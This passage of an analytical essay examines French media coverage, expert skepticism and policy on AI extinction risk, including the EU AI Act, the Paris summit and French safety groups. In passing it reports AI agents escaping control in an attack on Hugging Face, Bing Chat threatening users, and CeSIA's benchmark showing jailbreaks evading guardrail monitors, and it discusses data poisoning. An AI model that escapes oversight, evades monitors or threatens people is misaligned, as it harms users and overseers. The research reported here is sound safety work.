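| Entrevue: "Why do some experts fear..." | Nobody by name | Unnamed researchers | Yes |
| *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* | LeCun, Amodei | Yes | Yes, on both sides |

The table's sample is too small to measure how often French news reports quote a skeptic. If half of them did, two reports picked at random would still both lack one a quarter of the time. The articles also aren't fully independent, since Boursorama and RTL both drew on AFP. Euronews published its article in 13 languages, so its French headline is weak evidence of what editors in France think.

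A content analysis could settle the question. Researchers would draw articles at random from a press archive, count each agency report once, and have two people separately record who speaks and whether the argument appears. To estimate the share of articles that quote a skeptic to within 5 percentage points, they would need up to

0.25 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 384

articles for each period they wanted to compare. They would also need to separate the news pages from the opinion pages. Otherwise an essay by Antonio Casilli in Libération would count as evidence of how that newspaper's reporters cover AI.

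### How much room should a skeptic get?

Counting the skeptics in press coverage only makes sense with some idea of how many there should be. Climate reporting misled audiences when it gave one denier equal time with one scientist, because nearly all scientists agreed. AI researchers agree far less about extinction risk.

Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a survey of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site, ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10 percent or higher. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall, which is compatible with seeing a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Nearly 40 percent wanted to slow development of the most powerful models, 15.7 percent wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace.

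With 103 respondents, the margin of error would be about 10 points even if Cybernews had chosen them at random, and worried researchers may have been more willing to reply. Still, an article that quotes one worried researcher and one who isn't would represent this group reasonably well, unlike an article that quotes only worried researchers or only LeCun.

Alliancy reported the survey under a headline saying that researchers "mostly" fear how people will use AI, because 37.9 percent of the 103 respondents named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years. Another 28.2 percent named economic and political effects, and fewer chose alignment. But almost two-thirds also thought a major threat to humanity within five years was plausible. A headline about that finding would have been just as accurate and would have given readers a very different impression of the respondents.

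### "IApocalypse"

French commentators quickly began using the word *IApocalypse*, which combines *IA*, the French abbreviation for AI, with *apocalypse*. The word makes the claim sound religious before anyone has examined it. The philosopher Marianne Durano wrote in the Catholic publication Aleteia that it had sprung up within days around the 10 percent figure. The article on Developpez describes LeCun as rejecting an "IA-pocalypse", so the word was used both by people who took the danger seriously and by people who didn't.

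Durano accepts that reading. She calls transhumanism the latest form of millenarianism, the Christian heresy that predicts the world will soon end and a chosen few will survive. She takes this idea from the philosopher Denis Moreau, and it resembles older French comparisons between the singularity and religion. As evidence, she cites technology bosses' purchases of luxury bunkers and their many children, at least 14 in Musk's case. These choices may reflect how they see themselves, but extinction would kill their children too.

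Her argument about responsibility is better. She says that people who imagine AI eliminating humanity treat the two as opposing camps, which hides the fact that humans feed and program AI. In her view, the real conflict is among humans, and the engineers excuse themselves by blaming the machine. She asks why they don't just unplug it if they are so afraid of it.

Coxon's account of the race answers her question. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if everyone continues, and 9 percent if it alone stops. By stopping, it would lose its whole business and remove only a tenth of the danger. If all the companies stopped together, the danger would largely disappear, which is why Coxon and Amodei asked governments to get involved. This does not absolve anyone, and Durano could fairly reply that a company caught in a race still chose to enter it. But it shows that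 someone can sincerely fear a machine and still keep it running.

In her essay, she describes the attack on Hugging Face and says that the agents completely escaped their designers' control, which fits poorly with her claim that AI has no existence of its own. She then argues that extinction has already begun, because people have stopped having children and expect robots to replace them. Her source is Jean-Louis Constanza, co-founder of the French robotics company Wandercraft. On 17 September, he said on the morning programme of France Inter, the main public radio station, that countries with too few children would fall into mass poverty unless AI and robots took over human jobs. A falling birth rate is a real social problem, but it is a different danger from the one Coxon meant, and a society can correct it over several generations.

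Atlantico reacted faster. Two days after Coxon's posts, it published a five-person discussion under the label "Apocalypse", with an estimated reading time of 41 minutes. In the introduction, it rightly asked what AI systems can really do today and whether they could escape human control, but its choice of people to answer is more debatable. Laurent Alexandre appeared with an associate researcher at a Sciences Po technology centre, an entrepreneur who specializes in the politics of social networks, an economist, and an engineer whom Atlantico describes as an AI expert. Their biographies mention no research on alignment or on testing dangerous models. In the headline, Atlantico also attributed the fears to the "leaders" of Anthropic and OpenAI, although Coxon, whose posts had prompted the discussion, was an ordinary researcher who had just quit.

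### Why the same experts return

Alexandre's appearance on that panel was one of several. He debated AI on the parliamentary channel in 2025 and appeared before the National Assembly in April 2026. It makes sense for producers to invite someone like him again, because he is available, speaks clearly in French, holds a definite opinion, and is comfortable on camera.

Fame also reproduces itself. Suppose a producer has two equally good experts in the address book, one with three past appearances and one with a single appearance, and chooses between them in proportion to those numbers. The first has a 3/4 chance of getting the next invitation. After it, the expected share of all appearances that belong to the first expert is

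(3/4 × 4/5) + (1/4 × 3/5) = 3/4

which is the same as before. On average, a lead that began by luck never shrinks. Real producers look for new faces too, but a weaker version of this could keep a few names on air for years without anyone intending to favour skeptics or alarmists.

It is hard to tell whether editors changed their habits after 2025. Doubts about Luc Julia's part in creating Siri gave them a reason to present him more cautiously. The financial site Zonebourse did so in February 2026 but still gave him a whole article, which suggests that he kept his audience even though he lost some of the credit for Siri.

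The events themselves caused the larger change in coverage in September. The AFP report quoted only people who worked, or had just worked, for American laboratories, so neither Julia nor any other French expert appeared. A professor or essayist in Paris could discuss whether superintelligence is possible in principle as well as anyone, but French experts of every opinion had less to tell a reporter once the news was about what people inside the companies believed and what their agents had done.

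## Did skepticism shape French AI policy?

Skeptics had excellent access to the French state, and officials often talked about fear of AI much as the skeptics did. But the government had decided before ChatGPT's release to treat AI as a matter of industry and national independence, and neighbouring countries without famous skeptics often took similar positions. Skepticism probably contributed more to France's neglect of cheaper precautions than to its resistance to rules for AI models.

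### Policy before ChatGPT

In March 2017, Opecst, parliament's science and technology assessment office, published a report whose title called for AI that was "controlled, useful and demystified". Work on it had continued throughout 2016, according to the Assemblée nationale's record of a later meeting. Most of that work came before Ganascia's book on the singularity and Alexandre's on the war of intelligences, so members of parliament can't have got the idea that the public needed reassuring from either book.

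Cédric Villani's report followed in March 2018. Its six parts covered data, research, work, ecology, ethics and inclusion, and it prioritized health, transport, the environment and defence. Villani worried about opaque algorithms, discrimination and autonomous weapons. He devoted none of the six parts to machines that escape human control.

The Villani report's omission of extinction risk is weak evidence of skepticism. GPT-2 did not yet exist, and hardly any government treated extinction by AI as a practical matter. A House of Lords committee published a report on AI a few weeks later that was also mainly about the economy, skills and ethics, although Bostrom and Hawking, who had both warned of the risk, had worked in Britain.

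The state then narrowed Villani's programme. The Cour des comptes (2025) found in its audit summary that the first phase of the national strategy, from 2018 to 2022, had addressed only some of the issues he had raised. The second phase, which the government announced at the end of 2021 and mostly carried out from 2023, aimed mainly to spread AI through the economy. Officials therefore chose that aim about a year before ChatGPT came out, and well before reporters began asking LeCun whether AI threatened human survival.

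The economic view of AI lasted. CNFPT's *3ème concours d’administrateur territorial* (2025), an examination paper for future senior officials in local government, gave candidates four hours to discuss whether AI was an evolution or a revolution for local economic development. Their dossier opened with extracts from Villani's report. A focus on the economy is natural in an economics paper, but these candidates were learning to see AI in the same terms as the national strategy.

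### The 2024 commission

In September 2023, less than four months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up an AI commission. Its chairs were the economist Philippe Aghion, who won a Nobel Prize two years later, and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. Four of its members are especially relevant here:

- Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta
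- Luc Julia, then chief scientific officer at Renault
- Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral
- Cédric O, a former digital affairs minister who had become an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it

The commission included two of France's best-known skeptics and two people with a financial interest in the country's leading AI company, but nobody known mainly for alignment research. It also had members from Inria, Google DeepMind and the trade union CFDT, so it was not made up only of skeptics. The government could easily have added an alignment researcher if it had wanted to hear both sides of the dispute.

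The French Artificial Intelligence Commission delivered its report in March 2024. The English version, *AI: Our Ambition for France*, begins its introduction with a section on how AI dates back to the 1950s and is "nothing new". The next section describes AI as "a range of digital tools" already found throughout society. This is close to Julia's view that people should speak of AIs in the plural and think of them as tools. But the third section calls generative AI a major turning point, which sounds much less like him.

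The members warned against excessive pessimism and optimism, and expected neither mass unemployment nor automatic growth. They wanted the state to spend about €27 billion over five years on training, computing power, research and investment in companies. They considered this urgent largely because they feared France would fall behind and depend on foreign suppliers.

This fear doesn't require any opinion about superintelligence. France loses by buying all its AI from California even if AI turns out to be merely a useful office tool, and it loses more if AI turns out to be extremely powerful. Alexandre, who disagrees with Julia about nearly everything, had been making the same complaint since 2017.

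The commission also proposed a World AI Organization, so its members saw some value in international oversight. A skeptic who thinks AI poses no danger of extinction can still want such a body to deal with discrimination, monopolies or poor countries' lack of access to AI. Whether it would help with loss of control depends on its powers, for example whether its inspectors could examine an unreleased model.

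Aghion and Bouverot presented their conclusions to parliament on 26 March 2024, when they appeared before Opecst and the Senate's foresight delegation (Opecst, 2024). Institut Montaigne, a think tank close to business, had offered a respectable alternative two months before the commission reported. Its *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024) called for a French AI authority whose main job would be to rigorously evaluate the performance and risks of the most advanced systems. The institute had already published recommendations on "safe and trustworthy" AI in April 2023.

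The government partly followed this proposal when it created INESIA a year later, though not as a separate legal body. The skeptics on the commission therefore did not stop the state from setting up an institution to test models, if they ever tried to. Their presence could still have affected how much money and attention INESIA received.

### Codes of conduct instead of law

France's most consequential decision concerned the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, regulated AI mostly by its use. A program that sorted job applicants would face stricter rules than one that filtered spam. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament wanted to add duties for developers of *foundation models*, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on.

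European companies objected to the draft EU AI Act, and on 30 June 2023 more than 150 executives published an open letter warning that it would damage Europe's competitiveness and technological independence. Cédric O helped promote the letter, and LeCun signed it. The letter is one of the clearest cases of a leading skeptic and the French AI industry campaigning for the same thing.

On 30 October, the French, German and Italian economy and industry ministers met in Rome to discuss AI. In mid-November their governments circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models. Developers would instead follow codes of conduct and publish *model cards*, documents describing what a model can do, its limits and how its developer tested it. Companies would face no penalties at first, though the three governments left open adding some later if companies broke the codes.

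They argued that risk comes from the use of AI and not from the technology itself. LeCun makes the same distinction. Mensch argued similarly in public that month, saying that the Act had begun as a product safety law and should remain one.

The distinction is sensible for many products. Nobody licenses steel according to whether it might end up in a knife. It works less well when the fault is in the shared component and only its maker can find it. Suppose 1,000 companies build medical software on one model, and a proper check for a hidden flaw costs each of them €50,000. Together they would spend

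1,000 × €50,000 = €50 million

and might still miss the flaw, because they can't inspect the training. If the developer could do a better check once for €2 million, a rule that applied only to uses would be both more expensive and less effective. Small companies that buy models therefore have an interest in regulating the developers, even if nobody fears extinction.

### What Mistral wanted

Mistral had reasons to prefer codes of conduct. It had started in the spring of 2023 and was trying to catch up with American companies that already had lawyers, safety teams and far more computing power. It also released the weights of some of its models, and its founders feared obligations that a developer can't fulfil once other people have downloaded a model.

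Mistral also had good contacts in government. O had been digital affairs minister until May 2022, and both he and Mensch sat on the commission advising the government while France negotiated the AI Act. O's move from minister to shareholder led to accusations of a conflict of interest, which he rejected. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner in charge of the act and a former French minister, said Mistral was defending its own interests and not the public interest.

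Breton's criticism shows that French officials did not all agree. Like officials in Paris, he wanted Europe to have strong AI companies, but he thought binding rules were compatible with that goal.

Mistral's contacts with the government show that it had the opportunity to influence it, but do not prove that it changed the government's mind. Ministers had spent five years trying to create a French AI champion, so they needed little persuading to protect one when it appeared. In Germany, the AI company Aleph Alpha raised similar objections, and the government reached the same position without LeCun or Julia to advise it.

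Mistral's later conduct makes the independence argument look weaker. On 26 February 2024, less than four weeks after EU governments approved the final compromise, it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million in it. Several members of the European Parliament who had heard that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on American companies were understandably annoyed. A start-up may need an American partner to reach customers, but the deal suggests that officials should have distinguished Mistral's interests from European independence.

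### What survived in the AI Act

Negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act on the night of 8–9 December 2023. The three governments had wanted a voluntary system, but the Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to the companies that build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. In a letter to the French National Assembly, Šefčovič and Breton (2024) confirmed that the transparency rules would apply to existing models as well as new ones, and welcomed the Assembly's suggestion to review the law later.

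Developers of models with *systemic risk* must also reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, report serious incidents and test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave. The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's later threshold.

A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

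In July 2024, Mistral released Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. A model of that size reaches the European threshold when the number of training tokens is

10²⁵ / (6 × 1.23 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹³

or about 14 trillion, which is an ordinary amount for a leading model. So the threshold was not a distant concern that affected only OpenAI and Google. Mistral was fighting over rules that it could soon expect to apply to its own models.

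France got some of what it wanted. Developers who release their models openly are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the models pose systemic risk. The law also kept codes in another form, since a company can follow a code of practice to show that it complies. Unlike the November paper, the law keeps its duties in force even if the company ignores the code, and it lets the European Commission fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

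The law's introduction mentions risks from models that copy themselves and from difficulty controlling a model or aligning it with human intentions. France approved this text. French lobbying weakened the rules for models but did not keep loss of control out of European law.

On 11 December, two days after the agreement, President Macron was still complaining that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He objected to the cost of the rules for European companies and did not address whether the dangers were real. An official who fully agreed with Carlsmith's paper could have made the same objection, but would have found it harder to argue that the rules were not worth the cost.

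The safety chapter of the code of practice, published in July 2025, listed loss of control among four risks that developers of the largest models must assess. Mistral said it would sign the code. That same month, Mensch joined other European executives in asking for a two-year delay to major parts of the AI Act. The company was evidently willing to accept the code's chapter on extreme risk while still wanting less regulation overall.

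### From Bletchley Park to Paris

In November 2023, the same month as its paper with Germany and Italy, France signed the declaration at the first AI summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park. France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025 and gave it a much broader agenda.

| | Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Paris, 10–11 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Summit | AI Action Summit |
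| Agenda | Risks of frontier models, including misuse and loss of control | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
| Declaration | Warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Called for inclusive and sustainable AI, and also for AI to be safe and trustworthy |
| Signatories | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | About 60 countries and organizations, including China and India, but not the United States or Britain |

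The Paris summit dismayed some people who worried about extreme risks. Amodei called it a missed opportunity. The summit's declaration praised the meetings at Bletchley Park and Seoul and noted the commitments companies had made there, but added little about what governments should do if a model became dangerous.

Britain and the United States refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons, so their refusals are poor evidence for this criticism. The British government said the declaration was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety" and objected to heavy regulation, so a text that satisfied Britain would probably have been even less acceptable to him.

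The organizers could defend the broad agenda. They had put safety under the heading of trust, and Bengio and his colleagues had delivered the first *International AI Safety Report* in time for the meeting. Most of the countries invited don't train frontier models. Their ministers have good reason to ask whether AI will work in their citizens' languages or eliminate call-centre jobs, and they have less to contribute to a discussion of how to test a model in San Francisco.

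That defence explains why the organizers added subjects, but not why safety had to become a minor one. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Mistral, had promised to publish plans for handling severe risks by the Paris summit. The companies were to specify which risks would be intolerable and what they would do if they could not keep a model's risks below that threshold. The hosts could have spent a morning comparing these plans in public and asking companies that had missed the deadline to explain why. This would have taken little time away from work, culture or public-interest projects.

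The people in charge of the summit also shared the 2024 commission's outlook. Macron had made Bouverot, the commission's co-chair, his special envoy for the event. According to the National Assembly's record, its foreign affairs committee heard from three speakers at a round table on the summit: Google France's head of public policy, an adviser from the foreign ministry's forecasting centre, and Bouverot. None of them worked mainly on AI safety.

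The government's job titles also linked AI to industry. At a hearing on 18 March 2025, the Assemblée nationale (2025) listed Clara Chappaz as minister for AI and digital affairs, under the minister for the economy, finance and "industrial and digital sovereignty". At the summit, Macron had announced €109 billion in planned private investment in AI in France and launched the third phase of the national strategy.

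The United States and Britain were also moving away from the Bletchley approach, and neither was following French experts, so France's shift does not show that LeCun and Julia had persuaded its government. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks before the summit, and his administration wanted faster development. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the summit ended and put more emphasis on crime and national security.

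France, however, had a choice about the summit's name and agenda, and it began planning well before Trump's election. The international mood can explain why the final declaration was weak on extreme risk, but it explains less well why the hosts had already decided to make safety one of five themes.

### What parliament heard from LeCun and Bengio

Members of parliament heard both sides when Opecst consulted LeCun and Bengio for its November 2024 report. The deputy Alexandre Sabatou later recalled how much the two disagreed. LeCun had compared AI research to digging, saying that the diggers would sooner or later hit a layer of granite and progress would slow. Bengio had said that artificial general intelligence could come very soon.

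In the report, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin compared France's strategy with those of 17 other countries, six of them in the EU, and examined about ten plans for governing AI worldwide. Five of their 18 recommendations were for the Paris summit. These included dropping the exclusive focus on risk to cover all aspects of AI, and putting global governance under the United Nations.

Their request fits the agenda that Bouverot's team adopted but can't have caused it, because the five themes were already settled when the report came out, less than three months before the summit. Members of parliament and the organizers had probably reached the same view separately, or through years of hearing the same people.

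When the three presented the report, they quoted Marie Curie as saying that nothing is to be feared and everything is to be understood. The quote is an excellent reason to study AI but poor reassurance, because Curie died of a blood disease very probably caused by her long exposure to radiation. Radiation became much safer to work with once people understood it, largely because they learned what to fear about it.

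The rapporteurs also quoted a 1946 remark by the novelist Georges Bernanos that progress no longer lies in man but in technology. The official record gives the title of his book as *La France et les robots* ("France and the Robots"), but the actual title is *La France contre les robots* ("France Against the Robots").

The skeptics had plainly influenced the questions by April 2026, when Opecst held its next hearing on where AI was going. Opecst's president, Stéphane Piednoir, said in his opening remarks that members needed to understand how world models would surpass or even replace LLMs. Jean Ponce said he assumed they had invited him partly to talk about LeCun's version of world models. Raja Chatila told members that so-called reasoning models create only a kind of illusion of reasoning.

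Other evidence at the hearing fit poorly with LeCun's position. Patrick Pérez of the Kyutai laboratory said that in a year language models had gone from primary-school to university level in some fields. He attributed this to models that take time over an answer, break hard problems into simpler ones and use outside tools. He also described AI systems that create data for training other systems, and said that AI researchers were among those using the new programming agents. In the roughly 16 months since the report, AI progress had not hit a hard limit, if one existed.

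Piednoir admitted that some developments were arriving faster than Opecst had imagined. Sabatou's first question was whether progress would eventually hit a ceiling, and he set out both LeCun's and Bengio's predictions. LeCun influenced what Opecst's members wanted to know about, but they also considered Bengio's answer rather than simply repeating the skeptics.

The recommendations of the National Assembly's 2026 mission on education and culture do not mention extinction, but this does not show that the mission considered the risk negligible, since the topic was outside its subject.

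### Governments after Amodei's essay

In mid-September 2026, after Amodei called for slower AI development, Reuters collected reactions from industry leaders and from authorities in the United States, China, the EU, Germany and Spain. It quoted no French minister, but France's position can't be inferred from that, since a selection this small can easily leave out a government that has said a great deal.

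Germany's digital ministry said it took the developers' public warnings seriously and was following events closely. But it did not consider stopping AI development a viable option for Europe, and said that strengthening Europe's digital sovereignty required further development. This view of sovereignty is in line with French policy since 2018.

Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, was more open to international restraint. He said the debate about an agreement on managing AI risks was gaining ground, and compared some of the proposals to nuclear non-proliferation treaties. Spain has far less invested in a domestic frontier company than France has in Mistral. One would expect this contrast if industrial interests shape governments' positions, but one minister's remark doesn't prove that they explain it.

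A spokesman for the European Commission said that companies must prove their services are safe for people in the EU to use. Christine Lagarde, the French president of the European Central Bank, warned instead that the EU could be cut off from AI. She thought Europe had to become a producer of AI to keep its independence. She is independent of the French government in that role, so her warning can't be taken as the government's view.

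In China, the state-backed *Global Times* said Amodei's real purpose was to slow Chinese AI, preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of global governance. This is LeCun's charge of regulatory capture, applied to countries instead of companies, though Chinese officials could have arrived at it without him. Countries that are behind in the AI race, including France, have an obvious motive to suspect a leader who proposes that everyone slow down.

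### Were officials persuaded, or did they have other reasons?

It is hard to credit or blame the skeptics for most of France's resistance to regulation. Germany and Italy took the same position in November 2023, which suggests that LeCun's arguments were not necessary. All three governments also had industry ministers who wanted domestic AI companies and thought the proposed rules would hold those companies back.

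Opposing limits on French companies is also a poor indication of what a minister believes about extinction. Suppose one minister thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI development will end in catastrophe, and that French companies contribute 2 percent of the danger. Stopping them would reduce the risk to

10% × 0.98 = 9.8%

at the price of the whole French industry. A second minister, who puts the risk at 0.1 percent, would get it down to 0.098 percent by doing the same. Both may well decide to support Mistral.

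The two ministers should disagree much more about measures that work worldwide or cost industry little. If an international agreement could halve the danger, it would remove 5 percentage points of risk by the first minister's estimate and only 0.05 by the second's. The first should therefore value the agreement a hundred times as much, and should also want to pay for testing dangerous models.

By this standard, the Paris summit and INESIA are better evidence of skepticism than the AI Act is. France chaired the main international meeting on AI and did not make severe risk the priority. It set aside €36 million for evaluation and security, which was two-thirds of one percent of what the commission wanted the state to spend on AI each year. Five months after INESIA's inauguration, it had committed none of that money. A wish to protect Mistral doesn't explain either choice well, because reviewing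 safety plans and testing American models would hardly have harmed the company.

There are two possible explanations besides skepticism. A host may prefer announcing investments and broad agreement to holding a difficult discussion that could fail, particularly when the new American administration was hostile to the subject. The French state was also slow to spend much of its AI money, including money for purposes that every minister supported, so administrative delay may partly explain the unspent budget.

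Skeptics still probably made it easier for officials to neglect severe risks. With LeCun and Julia on the commission, an official could feel justified in leaving those risks off an agenda, since eminent specialists did consider them remote. In a country whose most famous AI researcher was Hinton, the same official would have had to explain why he was ignoring that researcher's view.

Better evidence would have to come from government records, such as minutes of the commission's discussions, drafts that show which member changed a passage on risk, or notes from ministers' meetings with Mistral before the November 2023 paper. If an early draft described loss of control as a serious risk and LeCun or Julia had that passage removed, that would be strong evidence of direct influence. If the first draft already left the subject out, it would seem more likely that the government chose them as advisers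 because it agreed with them.

Public opinion did not push officials towards faster AI development. In the OpinionWay poll for CeSIA, only 8 percent of respondents wanted to speed up AI in France and Europe, and CeSIA reports that reluctance crossed party lines. CeSIA campaigns on the subject, and respondents who dislike acceleration may not vote on it. But a government that wanted to spend more on testing powerful models would have had little to fear from voters.

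## Who in France argues that the risk is real?

Since 2022, a few small French organizations have tried to convince students, officials and voters that AI could cause a catastrophe. EffiSciences trains future researchers, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) presses for binding rules, and Pause IA wants to halt work on the most powerful systems. Two French-speaking researchers, Lê Nguyên Hoang and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, worry more about the algorithms that already choose people's videos and news. The organizations have received far more attention than one would expect given their budgets, but they have had little visible effect on French policy so far.

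### Ten days in the countryside

EffiSciences began in January 2022 and had about 20 volunteers and four employees by June 2023, according to *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* by Dana, Ségerie and Berthet. It also works on climate change and biological risks. In autumn 2024, it ran a seminar at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris that covered antibiotic resistance, pandemics and laboratory accidents (EffiSciences (2024)).

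Its best-known programme is ML4Good, a ten-day camp with two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees. It usually takes place in a rented country house. In the first days the trainees program for about seven hours a day, working up from the basics to building a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs. In the evenings they discuss research on AI risk.

Dana and colleagues report that 16 of the 36 people who attended the first two French camps became highly involved in AI safety. At about €900 per trainee, that comes to

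36 × €900 / 16 ≈ €2,000

for each person who became involved. Two hackathons (short programming competitions) drew about 150 students and cost some €12,000, but only three of the students became highly involved, at €4,000 each. EffiSciences reasonably decided to run more camps.

These figures come from the organizers and probably overstate the camps' effect. Anyone willing to spend ten days studying AI safety was already interested in it and might have entered the field anyway. Comparing the trainees with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a fairer test.

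EffiSciences also teaches a course at ENS and in a leading AI master's programme at ENS Paris-Saclay. Dana and colleagues admit that it recruited few people, partly because students who wanted an internship in AI safety couldn't find one in France. The field stayed small in French public research partly because hardly anyone could supervise the few good students who were willing to work on it.

### CeSIA's case from observed failures

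EffiSciences set up CeSIA in Paris in the spring of 2024. Its director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, had run EffiSciences' AI unit and co-wrote a 2023 paper on the limits of training models with human feedback. In a request on the funding site Manifund, CeSIA budgeted about $338,000 for its first year, and it had already raised $150,000. It had eight employees by the end of 2024, and Segerie (2026) puts the team at seven.

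CeSIA has a small team for an organization that does research, teaching, lobbying and publicity. On Manifund, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda asked whether it was trying to do too much. Florent Berthet, its head of operations, answered that the activities support one another and that CeSIA could drop some of them later.

CeSIA responds to the charge of science fiction by talking about things that have already gone wrong. It says its staff generally present the risks through demonstrated failures and avoid theories such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. In the talk *An introduction to AI Safety*, Segerie used the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users although its developers had trained it to help them.

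CeSIA's research follows the same approach. Its BELLS benchmark tests the separate programs that watch over a language model and are supposed to catch dangerous requests. Every program CeSIA tested did badly on at least one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, and detection rates fell below 34.2 percent. If a program catches 34 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that it catches five in a row is

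0.34⁵ ≈ 0.005

so a persistent user would almost certainly get through. These were the safeguards of 2024, and newer ones may be better. But the result supports the doubts about Yann LeCun's guardrails, because the programs often failed on situations that their training had not anticipated.

The approach suits a French audience that distrusts speculation, but it leaves a gap in the argument. Bing Chat's threats showed that its developers couldn't reliably control it, but it had no means of carrying them out. The argument for extinction risk also needs premises about how capable future systems will be and what they will pursue, which is the theory that CeSIA prefers not to discuss. A listener could accept all its demonstrations and still agree with LeCun that engineers will fix the faults as they go. Segerie has since presented more of the argument to a philosophy seminar. The announcement,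 ai-phi's *Are We Losing Control?*, mentions deceptive agents, the race towards superintelligence and AI's effect on biotechnology.

### The banks before the crash

CeSIA's *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* (2026) makes its case by comparing the AI industry to banking before the 2008 financial crisis. In August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told a meeting of central bankers that recent financial innovations had not made the world safer. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper "slightly Luddite". Three years later, some of the biggest American financial firms failed or needed rescuing.

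CeSIA blames the system's structure more than the bankers' character. Banks used their own statistical models to work out how much capital they needed to absorb losses. Under a voluntary programme, supervisors could read a bank's books but couldn't force it to change anything. The agencies that graded financial products were paid by the firms that sold them. CeSIA thinks AI companies are in much the same position today, since they largely test their own models and decide for themselves what counts as too dangerous.

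The comparison also reverses LeCun's argument about regulatory capture. He fears that leading companies will obtain strict rules that only they can afford to follow, whereas the banks had obtained weak rules. Both are forms of capture, but what European companies asked for when they objected to the AI Act in 2023 looks more like the weak rules the banks had obtained.

However, the comparison is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. Rajan was right, but experts have also dismissed plenty of warnings that came to nothing, and few people remember those. The banking crisis shows that poor supervision can let a danger grow unnoticed, but not how large the danger from AI is. One difference does favour CeSIA's argument, since governments could rescue the banks with public money after the crash, whereas nobody could reverse a permanent loss of control over AI.

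### Pause IA and the politician who agrees

Pause IA describes itself on the jobs site makesense as an association that warns French citizens and authorities about the grave dangers of the AI race and urges them to oppose it. It belongs to PauseAI, an international federation that wants a treaty to halt development of the most advanced general-purpose models until someone knows how to control them.

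Maxime Fournes, its president, has worked in AI for more than ten years, according to *L'IA n'est pas sans danger* (Maisonneuve, 2026), an admiring LinkedIn post. Gresea, a Belgian research group, interviewed him in *Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle*, under a heading that describes him as neither anti-technology nor a techno-optimist. The same issue has an interview with Le Mouton numérique, a French collective that argues for a social critique of AI, so at least one left-wing publication did not treat his position and the collective's as mutually exclusive.

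PauseAI and CeSIA have different ideas of what policymakers need. CeSIA provides officials with definitions, tests and draft rules. PauseAI thinks many politicians would accept that the danger is real but have no reason to act, because they would have to oppose a growing industry over an issue that voters haven't raised with them. PauseAI says that Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, made a similar point at its February 2026 conference, where she agreed with its position but asked for more public support.

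Campaigners have had difficulty turning public opinion into pressure. CeSIA's poll found plenty of support for a slowdown or a pause, but the London protest that PauseAI calls the largest on AI safety so far drew 300 people. The federation says it had spent less than $600,000 in three years across more than 15 countries and had enough money to last until October 2026. In France, it has advertised for a director to coordinate volunteers and set up local groups (PauseAI's *PauseIA France Director (Vacancy)*). Before the Paris summit, Pause IA planned an event with targets of more than 200 people and at least ten partner organizations.

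The demand for a pause is easy to understand, but a pause would be very hard to enforce. A treaty would need a definition of the models it covers, inspectors who can detect secret training, and the consent of the United States and China. Pause IA can reply that campaigners for arms control faced similar objections, and that a pause has no chance if nobody demands it. But its supporters can't achieve much through French votes alone, because pausing only Mistral would leave nearly all of the danger in place.

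### Hoang, El-Mhamdi and the algorithms in use

Maisonneuve also praises Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who runs the YouTube channel Science4All, for showing the "invisible" damage that recommendation algorithms do to democracies. Hoang and Fournes both warn about AI, but about different systems.

YouTube said in 2017 and 2018 that people watched about a billion hours of video a day and that its recommendations accounted for more than 70 percent of that. Changing the algorithm to shift just 0.1 percent of those recommended hours would redirect 700,000 hours of attention every day. A government, a company or a well-organized group of trolls would have obvious reasons to want that kind of influence, even without a superintelligence. An algorithm that maximizes viewing time is also a plain example of misalignment, since what keeps people watching may be bad for them.

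El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, who teaches at the École polytechnique, studies how machine learning behaves when an attacker supplies some of the data. A toy example shows why he considers large models hard to secure. Suppose 70 percent of online posts about a medicine call it safe and 30 percent call it dangerous, and an attacker may control up to 30 percent of the posts. The posts could all be honest, in which case 30 percent of people distrust the medicine, or the critical posts could all be fake, in which case nobody does. The data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can distinguish them, and any estimate of the share of people who distrust the medicine will be wrong by at least 15 percentage points in one of the two.

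In 2022, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and colleagues argued that large AI models can't be both highly accurate and secure when they learn from unverified text. Their reasoning was roughly that fake posts are harder to spot because honest people disagree about most things, and that training a larger model on more of this text gives an attacker more places to hide them. El-Mhamdi worked part-time for Google and resigned in 2023, complaining to the *New York Times* of research censorship.

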